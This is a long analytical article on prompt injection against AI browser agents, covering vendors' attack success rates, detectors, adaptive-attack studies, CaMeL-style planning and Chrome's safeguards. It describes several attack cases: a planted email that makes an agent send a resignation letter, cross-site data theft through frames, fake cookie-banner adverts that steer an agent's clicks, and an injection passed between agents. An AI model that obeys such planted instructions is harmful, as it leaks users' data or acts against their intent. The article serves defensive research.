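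In OpenAI's published example, an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats the instructions as genuine, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI used this attack to train the agent further.

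Training on attacks in this way is called adversarial training. In its ideal form, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst available attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}} L(\theta;\, x, A)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a user's task, $A$ is an injection, and the loss $L$ is high when the agent follows the injection. OpenAI's attacker searches for the injection that maximizes $L$, and retraining lowers that maximum. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the attacks the attacker can find, so the agent may still be vulnerable to others.

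OpenAI released a retrained agent to all Atlas users in December 2025, but the post gives no attack success rate before or after retraining. It also omits how many attacks the search found, how closely the simulator matches the real browser, and whether the new agent became worse at ordinary tasks. Zenity reported a working attack on Atlas twenty days later, so the update had probably not blocked every attack.

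### Anthropic's figures and their changing tests

Anthropic also uses RL, placing injections in simulated web pages during training and rewarding Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gives the first results for its browser extension, from August 2025. The company ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude acting on its own instead of asking for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. On a separate set of four attack types that exploit features of the browser, such as invisible form fields, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%.

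In November 2025, Anthropic switched to an adaptive attacker that tries and combines known techniques, with 100 attempts in each environment. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 both had a rate of 13.8% without safeguards, so the newer model was no more resistant by itself. Safeguards reduced the rate to about 2% for both.

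Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that no attack in the company's original test succeeded against Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and adopted one with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, people hired to look for weaknesses.

| Model and date | Attacker | Tries | Without new safeguards | With them |
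|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension preview, August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Adaptive, combines known techniques | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.5, retested in 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | Not stated | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | Not stated | 3.8% | 0% |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Attacks from professional red-teamers | Not stated | Not stated | 0.3% |

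The figures for Claude Opus 4.8, which came out between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, are harder to interpret. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack the model in 129 web environments kept out of its training. The article's headline gives a 31% hijacking rate before safeguards but doesn't specify whether that is a share of attempts or of environments. The rate per environment could be far higher than the rate per attempt for the same runs.

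The model, the safeguards, the attacker and the scoring all changed between the 23.6% and 0% results, so the two are not directly comparable. Since November, Anthropic has counted only attacks that the agent encountered, a restriction it did not mention in its August 2025 account. In the 2026 test, Anthropic also let the models reason at length before acting, used a new grader, and had people review the successful attacks.

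The measured benefit of Opus 4.5's safeguards depended heavily on the test. In the November test, the improved safeguards stopped more than four fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Against the red-teamers' attacks, the strongest safeguards from November lowered the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. They had evidently learned to catch the kinds of attack in the first test but missed most of the new ones.

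The fairest evidence of progress is the drop from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5, since both were tested on the new test without safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say which model the red-teamers were targeting when they wrote the attacks. If it was an older model, the attacks may exploit its weaknesses better than those of Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. The true rate could still be above zero. If each scenario is an independent trial, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time, because $(1-0.023)^{129} \approx 0.05$. In a more general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

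### A hundred tries at one per cent

When Anthropic announced the November results, it said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. At that rate, 100 independent tries have a 63% chance of at least one success. For $k$ independent tries that each succeed with probability $q$, the chance is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

Published results for repeated attempts are well below what the formula predicts:

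| Model and setting, no extra safeguards | One try | 200 tries, if independent | 200 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.7% | 75% | 17.5% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended reasoning | 0.3% | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, extended reasoning | 17.8% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The coding figures come from CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a second-hand summary of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, and the others come from VentureBeat's report on the same card. If tries against Opus 4.6 were independent, an attacker would reach a 78.6% success rate in eight tries, but reaching that rate took 200.

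Attack attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 1% of the time on average. If the rate is 1% in every situation, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time. If attacks instead always succeed in one situation out of a hundred and never in the rest, an attacker who faces a randomly chosen situation succeeds only 1% of the time, however often they try. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes.

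For the same reason, the 1.4% for Opus 4.5 doesn't show how many environments were vulnerable. If the agent encountered all 100 attempts in each environment, an average of 1.4 succeeded in each. Every environment could have had one or two successes, or all 100 attempts could have succeeded in 1.4% of the environments and none in the rest.

An attacker who learns from earlier tries has the opposite effect, because later tries are better than the first, so the independence formula does not give an upper limit. An injection that works can also be reused against other people whose agents run on the same model, so one discovery may lead to many successful attacks at once.

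Safeguards may help less against an attacker who makes many attempts. After 200 attempts, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 57.1% with safeguards and 78.6% without them.

### How injection detectors work

A detector is a separate program, usually a small model, that examines what the agent is about to read or do. Anthropic checks both. Detectors it calls probes scan each page or email for injections and warn Claude when they find a likely one. A classifier then compares Claude's proposed action with the user's request and blocks the action if they don't match.

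Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, compared 12 detectors on text and images from six attacks on web agents, including WASP and VPI-Bench. The text detectors work in several ways:

- A prompted detector asks a general model whether a passage contains a malicious instruction. PromptArmor does this with GPT-4o.
- A known-answer detector asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the passage. If the model fails to repeat the word, the passage has probably taken control of it.
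- An embedding detector turns the passage into a list of numbers and uses a simple classifier to sort it as safe or malicious.
- A fine-tuned detector is a language model that learned from labelled examples.

PromptArmor was the best single text detector. It caught 96% of VPI-Bench's web text and 61% of WASP's comments and issues. But it caught less than 1% of the text in one set of hostile pop-ups, where extra wording obscured the instruction, and none of the passages without an explicit instruction. When Liu and colleagues rewrote WASP's injections by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping their purpose, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%.

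Images helped detect some of these attacks. GPT-4o recognised 75% of the screenshots with hostile pop-ups, because a pop-up visibly changes the page, but none of those in which the attacker had made tiny changes to the pixels.

Training a detector on one attack did little to help it detect others. An embedding detector trained on half of WASP's examples caught 90% of the other half but none of the examples from other attacks.

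Combining the text detectors, so that an alarm from any one of them counted, raised the average detection rate only to 31%. It also wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issues. That seems low, but a page in this set had 6.7 such passages on average, and a single false alarm is enough to stop the agent. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless page is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0248)^{6.717} \approx 15.5\%$$

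An agent that read ten such pages for one errand would then have about an 81% chance of at least one false alarm.

### WARD and the pop-ups it missed

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, tried to solve both problems with a detector that reads the user's task, the page's code and the screenshot. It runs alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. They trained it in stages:

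1. It learned from about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless, based on 709 real web addresses and ten imitation platforms. The harmless examples include notices in the same places as the attacks, so that the detector can't simply flag every banner.
2. It learned from examples in which the page also tries to manipulate the detector, for instance by telling it to ignore suspicious content.
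3. An attacker model rewrote injections until they got past the detector, using a memory of what had worked before. Another model discarded those that were no longer real attacks, and the detector trained on the rest.

Both versions of WARD caught every attack in four benchmarks from other teams, including WASP and VPI-Bench. On ordinary WebArena runs, the larger version raised a false alarm at 0.25% of steps and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by about two out of 802. Without the second stage, its detection rate on VPI-Bench fell to 17% when the page's code and screenshot both contained a fake verdict that the page was safe. With that stage, it caught every such attack, although its training data had not included these fake verdicts.

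Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) then tested WARD on a different kind of attack in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, prove that the user is human or allow notifications. The visible text is not openly malicious, but the button leads to the attacker's page or downloads a file, and the button's target address appears only in the page's code.

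In the adaptive version, a small model received a description of the defence and its responses, and had up to ten rounds to improve each pop-up. The agent was Qwen3-VL-8B. These are the shares of runs in which it completed the attacker's goal before any alarm:

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed attack | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed attack | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
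| None | 89.3% | — | 92.0% | — |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |

WARD barely helped even against the fixed pop-ups, so its failure has little to do with adaptation. Its own attacker had searched for better ways to hide malicious instructions, but these pop-ups mislead without containing any, so they lay outside $\mathcal{A}$ in the notation above. The button's address was in the code that WARD reads, but WARD had apparently not learned to treat an unfamiliar destination as a warning sign.

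SnapGuard, which examines only screenshots, lost most of its protection once the attacker adapted by changing the background. Before that, nearly all its alarms had come from a check on image complexity, which plain borders around the test pages happened to trigger.

DeAction checks each proposed action against the user's task, much like Anthropic's classifier. It held up best for the browser agent but raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Anthropic's 2026 announcement gives no false-alarm rate for its own classifier or probes.

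Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack on the fixed pages, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser agent and 38.9% for the screenshot agent. The retrained detector had mostly learned to flag pop-ups. A better mix of harmless examples might reduce the false alarms, as it did in WARD's original training.

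The agent in these tests is a small open model, and about nine in ten of the fixed attacks succeeded against it when it had no defence. The results are strong evidence about the detectors, but they don't show how often Claude or GPT models would click on the same buttons.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences. Ten were designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed set of attacks or an automated method not adapted to the defence.

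In every automated attack, the attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each one works, and uses the best to produce the next batch. One version uses a language model to suggest changes to the best texts so far, while another uses RL to update the attacking model itself, as in OpenAI's system. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
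|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect malicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects malicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

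On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and calendars, as few as 1% of the fixed attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. An attack on Prompt Sandwiching, which reminds the model of the user's request, shows why such defences fail. It presented the hostile action as a step needed to complete that request, so the reminder did not help.

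MELON relies on an injected action appearing whether or not the user asked for anything. An attacker who knew this wrote injections that took effect only in the real run, which included the user's request. Many of the injections that got past detectors looked like ordinary workplace notes, so a detector that blocked them would also block many harmless notes.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The human result combines many tries by many people, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant was better than the search.

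Nasr and colleagues draw on a decade of similar failures in image recognition. Training on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection there, while training against attacks that improve along with the model gave some, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's loop and WARD's third stage are closer to the second approach than Meta-SecAlign is. WARD's results show that protection is still limited to the kinds of attack included in the search.

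These experiments don't show that Atlas or Claude's extension would fail as often. The team tested each defence mainly by itself, and AgentDojo's agents don't browse. The team's attackers also had a lot of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the detector's confidence score for each attempt. A real attacker may get less feedback.

### Raising the cost of an attack

OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It combines training, detectors, monitoring and confirmations to make attacks more difficult and costly. Anthropic also combines several layers of defense and says that injection attacks keep changing.

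This is compatible with what Nasr and colleagues found, because they tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers but found that stacking several did not solve the underlying problem.

The cost argument depends on whether the layers fail independently. If the model follows a share $q$ of injections and a detector independently misses a share $m$ of them, a share $qm$ gets through, which is 1% when $q$ and $m$ are both 10%. But an attacker who can test against both layers will look for texts that pass both, so the errors are no longer independent. Of the red-teamers' attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.5 alone, about 95% also got past the November safeguards ($16.7/17.6 \approx 0.95$).

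A lower success rate means attackers need more attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need on average about 6 to succeed once at a success rate of 17.6%, 26 at 3.8% and 333 at 0.3%. Some automated methods also require many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known method needs 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens.

But AdaptiveVPI's attacker needed at most ten rounds per page with a small open model. Its pages also worked unchanged on other agents, compromising Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer in 84% to 95% of runs on average. An attacker can therefore develop pages on a free model, where no company is monitoring the attempts, and then use them against other agents.

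Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on more than the number of tries. Suppose it costs $C$ to develop, reaches $N$ agents before the developer blocks it, succeeds with probability $q$ and earns $g$ each time. The attacker's expected profit is

$$Nqg - C$$

Adversarial training lowers $q$ and may raise $C$. OpenAI's rapid-response loop, which also copies attacks seen in real use and trains against them, is meant to lower $N$. Lowering $N$ should work well against mass attacks that earn a little from each victim. It gives less protection to a company executive whose inbox is worth a great deal to one attacker, because $N = 1$ may be enough.

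### Does training for task success change resistance?

The RL methods that raised scores on WebArena and live websites rewarded agents for completing the user's task, but not for ignoring injections. There appears to be no published comparison of an agent's resistance to the same injections before and after RL for task success alone.

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of training on injections. Opus 4.6 recognised many more injections than Opus 4.5 in RedTeamCUA, but Anthropic trains its models on both injections and tasks, and it has not released a version of either model without the injection training.

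The update rule suggests how training would affect an agent's response to injections. Suppose two of eight attempts follow an injection on a training page. If this ruins the user's task, those two score below the group's average, so group-relative optimisation makes following the injection less likely. If they still finish the user's task, all eight attempts score 1 and the agent learns nothing. In many of the successful attacks in StakeBench, the agent followed the injection and also finished the user's task.

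Most training pages probably contain no injections. The agent does see many legitimate instructions on them, and following these helps it earn the reward. RL could therefore make an agent more willing to follow instructions it finds on a page. This might matter most for attacks that present the hostile step as a requirement of the task, as WASP's do. But an agent that keeps better track of its goal may be harder to distract, so RL's overall effect is uncertain.

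A team could test this fairly cheaply by comparing three versions of a model like OpenWebRL's: before training, after imitation and after RL. It would have to report separately how often each version reached the injection, followed it and finished the attack. It would also need more cases than WASP's 84. If agents followed the injection in about 40% of those 84 cases, a difference of up to 15 percentage points between two versions could be due to chance.

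## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Detectors and adversarial training lower the chance that an agent follows an injection, but nobody has brought that chance to zero. A developer can also assume that some injections will work and restrict what the agent can do afterwards. Suppose an agent follows an injection with probability $q$, and the attacker gets one action from a permitted set $P$. If $\ell(a)$ is the loss from action $a$, the expected loss is at most

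$$q \cdot \max_{a \in P} \ell(a)$$

If an attack succeeds with probability $q$ of 1% and the agent can transfer $10,000, the expected loss per attempt is $100. If the agent can spend no more than $40, the expected loss is 40 cents, and even an attacker who succeeds every time gets only $40 per attempt. The limit has to be what Zenity Labs calls a hard boundary, set in ordinary software rather than in the model's prompt.

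### A plan written before the agent reads anything

In March 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning), which applies this idea to agents that use email, calendars and similar tools. It builds on a design with two language models that Willison suggested in 2023. A privileged model plans the tool calls from the user's request without ever seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

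Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program. It fetches the last email, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends the reminder to that address.
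2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address without showing it to the privileged model, and the "untrusted" tag carries over.
4. Before sending, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is on the user's trusted list, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

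Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no forwarding step and the quarantined model can't add one, so the instruction has no effect. The attacker could instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's original design would then have sent the reminder to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and added the tags to fix it.

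The tags follow a simple rule. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension that checks plans before they run, write it as a ranking from most to least trusted. A value $y$ computed from $x_1, \dots, x_k$ gets the rank of its least trusted input:

$$t(y) = \max\big(t(x_1), \dots, t(x_k)\big)$$

CaMeL tags values with their source and who may read them, so a policy can also stop the agent from sending a private document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

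### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. An email can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the policies on every tool call.

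Neither part requires the quarantined model to resist injection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for one such plan that holds however the quarantined model behaves. It also finds that an attacker who can see the details of blocked requests may learn private data from them, and that tags that follow data but ignore branching are too weak for some plans. For example, a plan might reply "yes" to a stranger if a private note mentions a merger, and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the note, so neither carries its tag, but the reply reveals whether the note mentions a merger.

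The guarantee can also fail when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An injection in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data, but the second agent included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent, and 0.0% when untrusted values travelled between agents in a separate channel.

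Reports disagree on how many tasks CaMeL can still complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance on AgentDojo with CaMeL as comparable to performance without it. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have caused some of CaMeL's failures, and the testers had an interest in favouring their own system. The planning model also matters, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance loss from their multi-agent version tended to shrink as models became more capable.

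### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

A tool that sends email always does the same thing, and a policy can check the recipient. A click is harder to check because it might close a banner, delete a file or submit a payment, depending on what is on the screen. The planner needs to see the screen to find a button or notice that a pop-up covers it, but this also exposes it to any text an attacker has put there.

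Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to this setting in January 2026. They argue that although the number of possible screens is practically unlimited, an agent at a given step is likely to face only a few kinds of situation. The planner can therefore write a branch for each one in advance. A typical part of the plan runs like this:

1. A quarantined vision model describes the current screen.
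2. Another quarantined call compares the description with a condition in the plan, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and returns true or false.
3. If the answer is true, the interpreter runs the branch that dismisses the banner, using coordinates from the vision model. If it is false, the plan moves on.

The planner never sees these answers, so its plans have to be long. They averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan was fallbacks that did not run. On one set of 60 OSWorld tasks, plans written this way completed 35 within three tries, while plans from a generic prompt completed 11.

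### What "57% of performance" means

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. For each of three agents, they took as many tasks as the agent had completed without the defence and tested how many it could still complete with the defence. They left out 30 tasks that OSWorld counted as successes by default.

| Agent | Tasks in the set | Completed on the first try | Completed within five tries |
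|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

Claude reached the 57% within five tries, and completed about half as many tasks on the first. As with Surfer 2's ten attempts on WebArena, a user would need a way to tell which try had worked, and repeated tries are risky for tasks with lasting effects. The undefended Claude scored 37.7% with a limit of 15 steps, compared with a published 58.1% with 50, so a full-strength agent could retain a smaller share of its performance under the defense.

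The table also leaves out any tasks that only the protected agent could complete. Foerster and colleagues ran UI-TARS, the weakest of the three, on all 339 tasks that OSWorld could score automatically. Judging by its score, it completed about 60 without the defence. With the defence, it completed 51 on the first try and 77 within three tries. The 19% improvement they report for small models therefore seems to compare three tries with the defence to one try without it.

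Most of the remaining performance depends on the planner. On the same 60 tasks, the three agents scored within 3.3 points of each other with five tries. Among nine planners compared on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12. A better planner should therefore recover some of the lost tasks without weakening the guarantee.

### A fake cookie banner

An attacker can't add steps to a plan written in advance, but can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner. Many plans include a step to dismiss cookie banners, so the vision model finds the fake one and returns its coordinates. The click opens the attacker's website, even though the agent has followed its plan and the attacker hasn't injected any instructions.

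The team tried two defences. One compared the screenshot with the page's code. It caught fake banners in static Google advertisements, where the code labels the frame as an advertisement, but missed them in a more flexible format that let the attacker replace the label. The other had independent models check the answer. They struggled to tell fake banners from real ones without blocking legitimate clicks, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels could fool them as well. This defence also raised token use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

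CaMeL's policies could not help against branch steering because Foerster and colleagues left them out. A rule about who may receive an email has no obvious equivalent for a click. Branch steering still gives an attacker much less freedom than an ordinary injection. With a single false answer, an attacker can misuse a routine step such as closing a banner. Redirecting a bank transfer would require several coordinated false answers, and would be possible only if the plan included a transfer.

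### Chrome's critic and its lists of sites

Google chose a less restrictive design for the agent in Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that the agent's planning model reads web pages and is therefore "inherently vulnerable" to injection. Besides training the model and scanning pages for attacks, Google tries to limit the damage in three main ways.

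The first safeguard is a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks every proposed action against the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page, so a hostile page can't pass instructions to it directly. It can veto an action and have the planner try again. However, the planner writes the proposals that the critic reads, so an attacker who hijacks the planner may still be able to influence the critic indirectly. The critic also has little information for telling a harmful action from the requested one when the two are similar. In StakeBench, attacks worked best when they promoted a product of the kind the user wanted, and "add these shades to the basket" would look fine to a critic that can't see the page.

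The second is a pair of lists for each task. The agent may only read sites on the read-only list, but may also click and type on sites on the read-writable list. Data can therefore come only from sites on either list, and go only to sites on the read-writable list. Suppose a user is logged in to 20 sites. An unrestricted agent could carry data from any one of them to any other, along $20 \times 19 = 380$ routes. If the task involves reading one site and writing to another, only one route remains.

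In the Comet attack, the user wanted a summary of a Reddit page. Neither Gmail nor the user's account page is relevant to that task, so these lists should have stopped the theft before the agent reached the login code. The browser enforces the lists reliably, but their protection depends on a model choosing the right sites. When the planner requests a new site, a version of the critic judges whether it is relevant. Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable list.

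The third is user confirmation. The agent must ask before it signs in with a saved password or opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks. A fixed list triggers the question for sensitive sites, so an injection can't stop the agent from asking. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Parker gives no figures for how often attacks succeed or how often the critic blocks legitimate actions.

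### How an agent undoes the same-origin policy

Chrome's lists extend the same-origin policy, the browser rule that the Comet attack got around. A page's origin is its protocol, host name and port, so `https://bank.com` and `https://attacker.com` are different origins. Scripts from one can't read the other's pages or stored data without permission, even when one page displays the other in a frame and the user can see both.

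An agent that reads the whole window, as a person does, sees both as well. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the University of Washington study mentioned earlier, show how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame showing a private page from another site.
2. The user asks the agent for a summary.
3. An injection on the attacker's page makes the agent include the frame's contents and enter the summary into a form.
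4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the private text.

The attack requires the private site to allow other sites to frame it, which many sites refuse, and the browser to send the user's login cookies to the framed page. A hostile advertisement in a frame can also steal from the page around it, even if the private site doesn't allow framing.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner built test pages on separate domains and ran the experiments by hand in January and February 2026. They tested Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome, Claude's Chrome extension, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Comet. They carried out a theft in full only against Atlas, in its agent mode. For Gemini, Claude and Comet, they showed only that the agent had the access a theft would require. Brave, Edge and Firefox were safer, but their agents could also do less.

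The study shows that in several of these browsers, the separation between sites is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. It doesn't measure how often an injection would succeed. Microsoft, whose Edge was among the more restrictive browsers, helped fund the work through gifts. Google, Brave and Microsoft acknowledged the findings. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end injection attack, although the published study includes one on Atlas.

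### Lost tasks and tired users

A plan fixed in advance works poorly for tasks that depend on context, such as following the instructions in a setup file. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 published defences they surveyed could not support such tasks. They also tested several defences, though not CaMeL, with GPT-4o-mini. Among those tested, Progent stopped nearly all attacks that tried to switch the agent to an unauthorised tool, but it cut the agent's task success to below 30%. It did little against attacks that gave the agent false facts and let it draw the wrong conclusion, which is also how branch steering works.

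User confirmation lets a developer keep some of the tasks that a fixed rule would block, but it depends on the user's attention. Willison worries that people who face constant requests for approval will start saying yes to everything, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. He argues this from experience, without measurements. RedTeamCUA's two success rates for attacks on Operator, 7.6% with an attentive user and 30.9% with one who approved everything, give some idea of what is at stake. If a user pays attention in a share $v$ of runs and approves everything in the rest, the expected rate is

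$$30.9\% - 23.3\% \cdot v$$

which is about 19% for someone who is attentive half the time. Asking less often may therefore be safer, as long as the agent still asks before the actions that matter.

Someone also has to write the policies, which in CaMeL specify who may receive which data. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage this, because he still finds it hard himself after two decades in the field. Wang and colleagues leave open how willing and able users are to take part in these defences.

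The hardest tasks combine private data, untrusted text and a way to send something out. An agent that answers email needs all three, and all three are on the same website. Chrome's lists can't separate a stranger's message from the rest of the inbox when both come from Gmail. CaMeL can, because it tags individual values, but under CaMeL an agent that replies to strangers will often need the user's approval. A simpler rule, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the user would let the stranger do, which would be safe but would rule out much of what people want an email assistant for.

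### Whether to deploy an agent that can be fooled

On 8 December 2025, the day Google published its design for Chrome, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a more cautious position in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. He considers the usual comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it suggests that a complete fix, like parameterised queries, will eventually arrive. He argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated because language models don't separate instructions from data.

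He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into misusing them. Developers should limit the model's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a language model. They should also log failed tool calls, which may reveal that someone is still refining an attack. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may not be suitable for it.

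Parker agrees that injection is an open problem, but argues for releasing the agent with limits. Like OpenAI, he relies on several layers of defence to make attacks harder, and he says Chrome's automatic updates can deliver fixes quickly. Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break through the security boundaries. Parker says the right limits are hard to set before seeing how they affect people's actual tasks. This is a reasonable argument for a limited release, but early users bear some of the risk while Google adjusts the limits.

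Both positions call for limits that hold after an injection succeeds. They differ mainly on how much a developer should rely on a model to enforce those limits. Chrome's fixed list of sensitive sites would satisfy David C's advice, but the critic might not, because it is another language model that an attacker may be able to confuse.

David C suggests judging a system by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. An agent that can only compare blinds and fill a shopping basket easily passes this test, because the user still has to pay. An agent that can read and send a company executive's email passes only if something other than the model controls where the messages go.
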